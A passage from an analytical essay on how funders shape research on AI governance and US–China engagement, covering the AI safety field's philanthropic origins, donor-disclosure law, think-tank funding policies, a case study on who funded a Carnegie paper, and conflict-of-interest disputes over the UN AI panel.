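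Oostrom found that the trials were similar in length, dosage and the patients they enrolled, and that adjusting for differences in these hardly changed the result. Most of the effect arose because trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. Adding unpublished trials shrank the gap. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other rules and habits changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

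Oostrom also found that companies tested drugs that were more effective and chose weaker ones for comparison. A simple comparison of company-funded trials with other trials therefore mixes the effect of sponsorship with the effect of the companies' choice of drugs. Comparing reports on China by funder has the same problem.

Researchers can't randomly assign funders to Carnegie scholars, but they could compare reports on the same Chinese institution or policy by groups with different funders. They would also need to find unpublished reports. If a think tank dropped a sceptical paper after seeing the first draft, every published paper could be honest and together they could still give too hopeful a picture.

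### Technology money and think tank money

Studies of technology companies' funding provide more evidence about research topics and attention than about conclusions. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment. A small group of scientists with long-lasting industry relationships accounted for much of this research. Research with industry ties was less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. The companies may be influencing what gets studied, but scientists interested in other questions may also be more willing to work with them.

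*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covered about 49,800 AI papers. Those with Big Tech funding made up a declining share of papers at top AI conferences, but their citation influence grew, and they tended to cite one another. The pattern is similar when a foundation pays for a dialogue and then for a report that cites it, although researchers often cite colleagues because they work on the same problem. The study did not test whether funding changed what the papers concluded.

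Evidence on think tanks is usually weaker. In the Quincy Institute brief *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, Freeman (2023) reported a clear correlation between arms industry funding and recommendations on the war that would benefit the industry, but did not try to establish causation. Analysts who favour arms deliveries to Ukraine may attract contractors' money, or may work at institutions that contractors have supported for decades.

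### How philanthropy built the AI safety field

Philanthropists helped create the field of AI safety, whereas donors in medicine and nuclear policy entered fields that already existed. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff traced how Open Philanthropy became the field's main grantmaker after 2016. By 2023 it had granted $330 million for courses, conferences, fellowships, academic research and new organisations. Campos and Schiff wrote that this money let the foundation express "its strategic preferences and ideology" in many ways.

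AI safety had no established degree programmes or credentials, so early funders often had to choose people without the usual evidence of ability. They funded forums that published research without formal peer review, and training programmes run by people from unusual academic backgrounds. A grantmaker's idea of good work could therefore affect who entered the field and what they learned.

Funders also received poor feedback on whether their grants worked. A foundation that wants cleaner rivers can measure the water, but Campos and Schiff pointed out that one trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe cannot easily tell which grants helped. It has to rely on its own theory of the danger. Dialogues with China are hard to evaluate for the same reason. If the two countries avoid an AI crisis, participants may credit the dialogue even if no crisis would have occurred without it.

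Their chapter is a history based mainly on published sources, so it cannot measure the effect of a grant. It also describes more disagreement than would be expected if donors had complete control. Despite their shared funding, people in the field argue about whether to slow AI development, whether Anthropic does more good than harm, and whether Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was a mistake.

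A single foundation probably has a harder time shaping China specialists, because they can work for other employers. The history applies better to newcomers, especially those who learn about China through an AI safety fellowship and have never worked outside that network.

### What carries over to research on China

A foundation that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has a practical reason to want the truth about whether its methods work, because it gains nothing if a report wrongly persuades it that Beijing will keep a promise. A drug company, by contrast, can profit from a misleading trial, so the medical comparison is less damaging to engagement research than critics might think.

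Commitment to a goal can still affect judgement. A programme officer who has spent years supporting dialogues may find it hard to accept that they are useless. Pelopidas takes this kind of interest seriously, and his research programme refuses money from campaigners for nuclear disarmament as well as from weapons makers and the defence ministries of nuclear-armed states. Oostrom's results don't show whether he is right to treat these funders alike, because they concern financial incentives. It is easier to match a financial incentive to a particular drug than to match a funder's ideals to a particular conclusion.

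The medical risk ratios cannot be used to estimate bias in China research. Drug trials have standard outcomes, such as the change in a patient's depression score, and most trial reports declare who funded them. But a policy report may support both dialogue and chip controls, and its author may work on several grants at once. A ratio of 1.34 could be far too high for engagement research, or too low, since interpretation plays a larger role there.

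The lesson about unpublished work applies better to think tanks, although the closest thing they have to a trial registry is a grant notice. The notices for Sheehan's project show that it existed, so a reader can check that it produced reports. They do not list the questions he planned to ask, and a notice of general support may not mention any project.

In the interview with Cuéllar, Jon Bateman half-jokingly suggested that think tanks could publish lists of the money they had refused and the reports they had decided not to release. He thought this might create some strange incentives. Such lists would still let outsiders see whether sceptical reports on China were less likely to be published than hopeful ones.

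## Disclosure rules and how organisations apply them

Most of what outsiders know about the funding of engagement research comes from grant notices and donor lists that no law required anyone to publish. Lawmakers wrote American disclosure rules mainly to catch tax abuse, undeclared government money and the hidden work of foreign powers. An American foundation that pays for a study of Chinese AI policy raises none of those concerns, so the law requires little disclosure of such funding.

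### What American tax returns reveal

A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one family or company, files a yearly tax return that anyone may read. The return must list every grant with its recipient, amount and purpose, and name anyone who gave the foundation $5,000 or more. Public charities, which draw support from many sources and include most think tanks, report their large donors to the tax authorities but can remove the names from the public copy. Since 2020, most other non-profits, including groups set up mainly for advocacy, have not had to give the tax authorities their donors' names.

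Money is therefore much easier to trace forwards from a foundation than backwards from a think tank, but tracing it is still slow. An organisation that uses the calendar year can file its return as late as November of the following year, so a grant made in January 2025 might stay out of the public record for 22 months. By comparison, the US and China took four months in 2026 to go from restarting talks to agreeing on a channel for AI incidents.

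Money that goes abroad can be even harder to follow. A public charity reports its grants to foreign organisations by region, purpose and amount, but does not have to name the recipients. If a charity funded a group in Beijing, its return might show only a sum for East Asia.

Donor-advised funds also hide sources. The donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go. The sponsor legally owns the money and lists the grants as its own, without connecting them to the donor. For years, Open Philanthropy made many of its grants through such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Outsiders knew where that money came from because Open Philanthropy disclosed it, but another donor could have used the same arrangement and stayed anonymous.

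Some donors give through a company, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan have done with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. An ordinary company publishes no tax return, so if it gives to a public charity that withholds its donors' names, a large grant may leave no public trace. New wealth at Anthropic could make this a bigger problem for China research. If many employees give through donor-advised funds, outsiders may no longer be able to count the field's funders, even if there are more of them.

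### Witnesses and foreign agents

The House of Representatives requires more disclosure from people who testify before its committees. Witnesses from outside government must disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing and date from the past three years. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The House kept these requirements when it adopted new rules in January 2025.

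The rule does not cover grants from private foundations. If Matt Sheehan testified about Chinese AI policy on Carnegie's behalf, he would have to report a relevant grant from Japan's foreign ministry but not one from Good Ventures. Scholars often testify in a personal capacity, which can exempt even their employer's government grants from disclosure. The Senate has no equivalent rule that binds all its committees, and witness rules do not apply to informal events such as Bernie Sanders's panel with two Chinese speakers.

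The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers people who try to influence American policy or opinion for a "foreign principal". That term includes foreign governments, political parties and companies, private individuals abroad, and Americans whose permanent home is in another country. Foreign money alone does not require the recipient to register. The recipient must also act at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. A grantee that takes money from Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, and then writes what it likes is in a different position from one that lobbies Congress because Tallinn asked it to. The act also exempts genuine academic and scientific work, unless it extends to political activity.

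In January 2025 the Justice Department proposed a new test for one of the act's exemptions, which covers work that does not mainly serve a foreign interest. In February the attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and to rely otherwise on civil enforcement and guidance. Neither step would require a think tank to disclose a grant from an American foundation. For the act to apply to safety groups, politicians who accuse them of serving Beijing would have to show that someone abroad was directing the work.

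US universities must separately report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered stricter enforcement. These reports could reveal Chinese money at a university research centre, but not the $97 million that Open Philanthropy gave to Georgetown's CSET. Britain opened a register of foreign influence in July 2025, which could matter to the research groups in Oxford. But it too covers people acting at the direction of foreign states, so an American foundation's grant to an Oxford lab would not need to be registered.

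### What organisations choose to publish

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures publish grant notices that go well beyond what the law requires, and some also disclose personal ties. Open Philanthropy's notice of its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 disclosed a relationship that would not have appeared in a tax return: Holden Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI.

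These notices are also the best public source on the funding of IAPS and the Safe AI Forum, but they identify only the organisations' general funders, not who paid for a particular report or meeting.

The Carnegie Endowment publishes a list of donors each year. The policy on its *Support Carnegie* page bars donors from approving drafts, choosing who takes part in a project or influencing its findings. Carnegie allows anonymous gifts only rarely and with its board's approval. The only anonymous donor listed in its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) is a family foundation that gave $5,000. Carnegie accepts government money only from liberal democracies whose interests align with its own, which rules out the Chinese government.

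Carnegie also states that it takes no institutional policy positions. This protects its scholars, because a donor who dislikes a paper cannot complain that it contradicts Carnegie's position, and another scholar can publish the opposite view. The policy does little to address selection, because Carnegie says it works with donors who share its goals and mission.

Concordia AI discloses much less and has named neither its clients nor its donors. It has a reasonable argument for discretion, because a Chinese company might not hire an adviser that announced the contract, and naming a foreign donor could cause trouble with the authorities.

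Other AI groups have adopted stricter rules on some points. The *Funding principles* of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, separates the two foundations that paid its starting costs, a third that gives general support, and seven sources of money for particular programmes. CFG also discloses that one of its founding donors has backed pro-climate and pro-European political parties, which is information few think tanks volunteer. For one gift from a donor-advised fund, CFG names both the sponsor and the account, the LAD Climate Fund. For another, it names only the sponsor, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the money could have come from any of that sponsor's many donors.

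Encode names seven funders on its *Donate* page and says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at the leading AI companies. It accepts gifts from those companies' ordinary employees, who it says want their industry regulated. The ban depends on a donor's job, so it allows gifts from an early Anthropic engineer with a fortune in shares, or from an early investor such as Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund is on Encode's list. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on how AI should develop, refuses all commercial contracts but works with AI companies as partners.

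The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Our Contributions Policy* (2020) gives donors no say over the institute's publications and events. The institute generally names donors who give $10,000 or more, but donors of any amount can choose to remain anonymous, which makes the rule weaker than Carnegie's.

| Organisation | Funders named | Amounts given | Project-level funding shown | Conflict policy published |
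|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | Yes | Exact, for each grant | Yes, for project grants | Some notices disclose staff ties |
| Carnegie Endowment | Yes, with rare exceptions | In seven ranges | By programme, not by paper | Donors have no say over drafts or findings |
| Concordia AI | No | No | No | No money from governments or political groups |
| CFG | Yes | Not on its funding page | Programme donors listed as a group | No main funding from governments or companies |
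| Encode | Yes | No | No | No money from companies, foreign governments or AI executives |
| Montreal AI Ethics Institute | Usually, from $10,000 | Not promised | Not promised | Donors have no control over publications |

The last column covers several different promises. A rule that keeps donors away from drafts guards against donors telling authors what to write, and a ban on company money guards against one kind of bias. Neither requires an author to declare their own investments, consulting work or marriage, although medical journals routinely ask for this.

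In January 2025 the Quincy Institute rated the funding disclosure of 50 leading American foreign-policy think tanks on a five-point scale. It judged 9 fully transparent and 23 partly so, and called the other 18 "dark money" think tanks because they revealed nothing about their donors. Its database concentrates on money from foreign governments, the US government and military contractors, so a think tank could earn full marks while depending on one foundation, without the database drawing attention to it. The ratings also apply to institutions, so a high score does not show who paid for a particular report.

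### Who paid for Carnegie's June 2025 paper?

The acknowledgments in the paper by Singer and colleagues on China's answer to the AI safety institutes mention no funder. This breaks no rule, since Carnegie's policy is that donors to a project "may be acknowledged".

Carnegie published the paper under its Technology and International Affairs Program, according to the paper's web page. Carnegie's 2024 donor list is grouped by programme, and 14 donors gave to this one between July 2023 and June 2024. The Ford Foundation is in the top range, for donors that gave Carnegie at least $2 million in total. Google gave between $550,000 and $999,999, and OpenAI between $100,000 and $249,999. A reader concerned only about safety-oriented philanthropy might not expect to see two AI developers on the list. These ranges cover each donor's total giving to Carnegie, which may include gifts to other programmes,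 and the list does not break them down.

The Tides Foundation, one of the larger donors, gave between $1 million and $2 million, and the Carnegie Endowment credits it with supporting work on AI. Tides is a public charity that manages donor-advised funds, so the money may have come from someone else.

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures is on the list, but that does not show that they paid nothing. The list covers only cash received within those twelve months. Open Philanthropy made its first grant for Sheehan's project in March 2022 and the second came in April 2025, so the payments could easily have arrived before or after that period. Effective Ventures, a charity that grew out of effective altruism, is also missing from the list, although Carnegie thanks it elsewhere in the same report for more than $200,000 for nuclear research. Its money may have arrived outside the twelve months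 or under another name.

The 2025 edition, linked from the Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Reports* page, is the one to check for the second grant. Assuming Good Ventures gave nothing else, it would belong in the $250,000 to $549,999 range if Carnegie received the whole $443,732 at once, or one range lower if the money came in two equal yearly payments. Either entry would confirm that the programme got the money but would not connect the grant to the paper.

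On the funder's side, Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research* (2025) gives the grant's purpose as research on "the international AI governance ecosystem and frontier AI companies". The June paper fits the first half of that description reasonably well. But Good Ventures did not link the grant to any publication, and Sheehan, who led the project, is not one of the paper's authors. The award also came only two months before the paper, which drew on dozens of interviews, so much of the work had probably been done by then. The first grant's two-year term had ended about a year earlier, though Carnegie may still have had some of the money.

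The second and best piece of evidence linking Good Ventures to the paper is Oliver Guest's salary at IAPS, the smaller institution. IAPS announced the paper on its website as the work of Singer and colleagues and identified Guest as an IAPS researcher. Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the recorded money for IAPS, including grants for salaries, so it very probably paid for part of his time. The announcement does not identify Karson Elmgren as IAPS staff, so who paid for his time is a separate question.

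Good Ventures probably funded some of the work, but public records do not show how much. Carnegie's endowment or another donor may have paid for the rest. The endowment covered $17.3 million of Carnegie's $49.9 million in spending in the year to June 2024, or about 35%, so some of Carnegie's research cannot be traced to a living donor.

Carnegie could probably answer the question easily. About 94% of the cash and other financial gifts it received that year were restricted in purpose or timing, so its accountants have to track which money paid for what. One sentence in the acknowledgments naming the funders and the dates of their grants would have spared the reader the search. The acknowledgments could also have stated that no funder saw a draft, if that was true.

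### The UN panel and its funders

The United Nations faced a more public version of this dispute in 2026. The General Assembly had created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the technology's opportunities, risks and effects, and in February the Assembly appointed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. According to the UN's *FAQ*, members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict.

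Governments were arguing about the panel's independence before it had written anything. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. Britain said trust in the panel's independence would decide whether anyone used its reports.

In July, just after the panel's preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the UN had disclosed only the names of the panel's funders. These were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The UN had not published the amounts, the conditions or the members' declarations. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". They also questioned why the report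 gave so much space to catastrophic risk, which matched the research interests of some prominent members. They thought the panel could answer this question about agenda setting by explaining how it had ranked its topics.

Tucker and colleagues asked whether governments could filter the panel's conclusions, as governments do when they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. The UN had already said that the panel's findings need no UN review or approval, and that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues wanted a firmer separation because the secretariat is part of a UN office with its own policy aims.

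On September 25, Ahmed (2026) made the harsher accusation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleging that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several funders of engagement research fit that description, including Open Philanthropy and Tallinn.

As the headline of Ahmed's article indicates, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, described the UN's safeguards more favourably, as an example of good practice. He wrote that the UN had assessed declarations before nominating members and had agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal (stepping aside from a decision).

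These accounts are compatible. A few donors and companies pay for much of the AI field, so an organisation that looks seriously for conflicts among 40 leading experts will find some, and acknowledging them is a sign that it looked. But readers who cannot see the declarations have to trust the UN's judgement about which conflicts mattered. An acknowledged tie to a donor also does not show that any member changed the report because of it.

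Other scientific bodies differ in how openly they handle declarations. Tucker and colleagues noted that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a public database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a standing committee review them in confidence. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (2024) requires declarations from lead authors, review editors and technical staff as well as the leadership. A think tank could copy the IPCC's method if public declarations would put off good authors, although only people who trust the reviewers would find a confidential review convincing.

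Kahl's main concern was that institutions check one decision at a time. Bengio sits on the advisory board of a British government programme that funds research on AI alignment. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the non-profit he founded, for a project he leads. When a member of the House of Lords asked about this, the government replied that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not say what interests the board's members had declared. Kahl pointed out that advisers can also shape a programme's priorities before anyone applies. He raised this as a question for the institutions, not as an allegation against Bengio. Much the same question applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because some of its evaluators work in the field they judge.

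### Arguments over fuller disclosure

The most common objection to more disclosure is that it reveals ties but not their effect. *Tech Policy Press* published Tucker and colleagues' article on the UN panel with a note that the outlet had received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also pays for the panel. Dignum also disclosed that she had served on the UN body that first recommended creating the panel. A reader who knew only about these ties would have expected the article to favour the panel, but it was critical.

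Disclosure can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The effect may be weaker among policy analysts, who have reputations to protect and write for readers who can check their sources, but organisations that disclose a funder still need to keep it away from the draft.

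The best reply is that nobody can study the effect of funding without knowing who funded what. Medical researchers could compare company-sponsored trials with others because most of the trials had declared sponsors. Anyone attempting the same comparison for reports on China has to guess, as the search for the Carnegie paper's funder shows. Tucker and colleagues call disclosure insufficient and want to add recusal rules and to pool funding so that no single donor's money pays for a particular output. Pooling would suit a UN body but would be harder for a think tank whose donors each want to support a particular programme.

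A second objection is that critics can use donor lists to imply guilt by association. Encode publishes its supporters, and the Stanford student article about a coordinated "slowdown narrative" used that list against it. An organisation that hides its donors avoids this, so disclosure can put open organisations at a disadvantage. The risk that disclosure would deter people from giving was also part of the reason the Supreme Court in 2021 struck down California's requirement that charities give the state their major donors' names.

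Insinuation is most effective when details are missing. The Stanford article linked Page Hedley to FTX money, for example, but the link looked weak once readers compared the dates. Donor lists that included dates, amounts and purposes would let readers check other accusations in the same way. A list of names alone helps accusers far more than defenders. There is a good case for exempting small private donors, who are unlikely to sway a think tank and may suffer most from exposure. Carnegie, for example, lists only donors who gave $5,000 or more.

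The most serious objection to disclosure is the risk to people who attend confidential dialogues. A Chinese scientist named alongside a foreign foundation may have to explain the connection to an employer or the security services. An American participant may face questions from Congress about contacts with Beijing. If organisers had to publish guest lists, the people most at risk would stay away, leaving mostly participants whose governments had approved what they would say.

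Most of this danger comes from naming participants, and an organiser can name the funder without naming them. The Carnegie Endowment did this when it reported that Schmidt Futures, one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, supported its unofficial US–China dialogue on AI. The donor list shows that Schmidt Futures gave Carnegie between $25,000 and $99,999 that year for its Asia programme. Readers can therefore see, without any Chinese participant being identified, that Schmidt's money has supported both this dialogue and the think tank that wrote most sceptically about China's safety debate.

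Even naming the funder could be dangerous if a meeting is small enough for people to work out who went, or if the Chinese host needs official permission to take foreign money. The organiser could publish the funding a few years late, or show the accounts to an outside reviewer who agreed to keep the names secret. Either would protect a scientist in Beijing, but a senator deciding now whether to trust the meeting's joint statement couldn't wait for the late publication and would have to rely on the reviewer's word.
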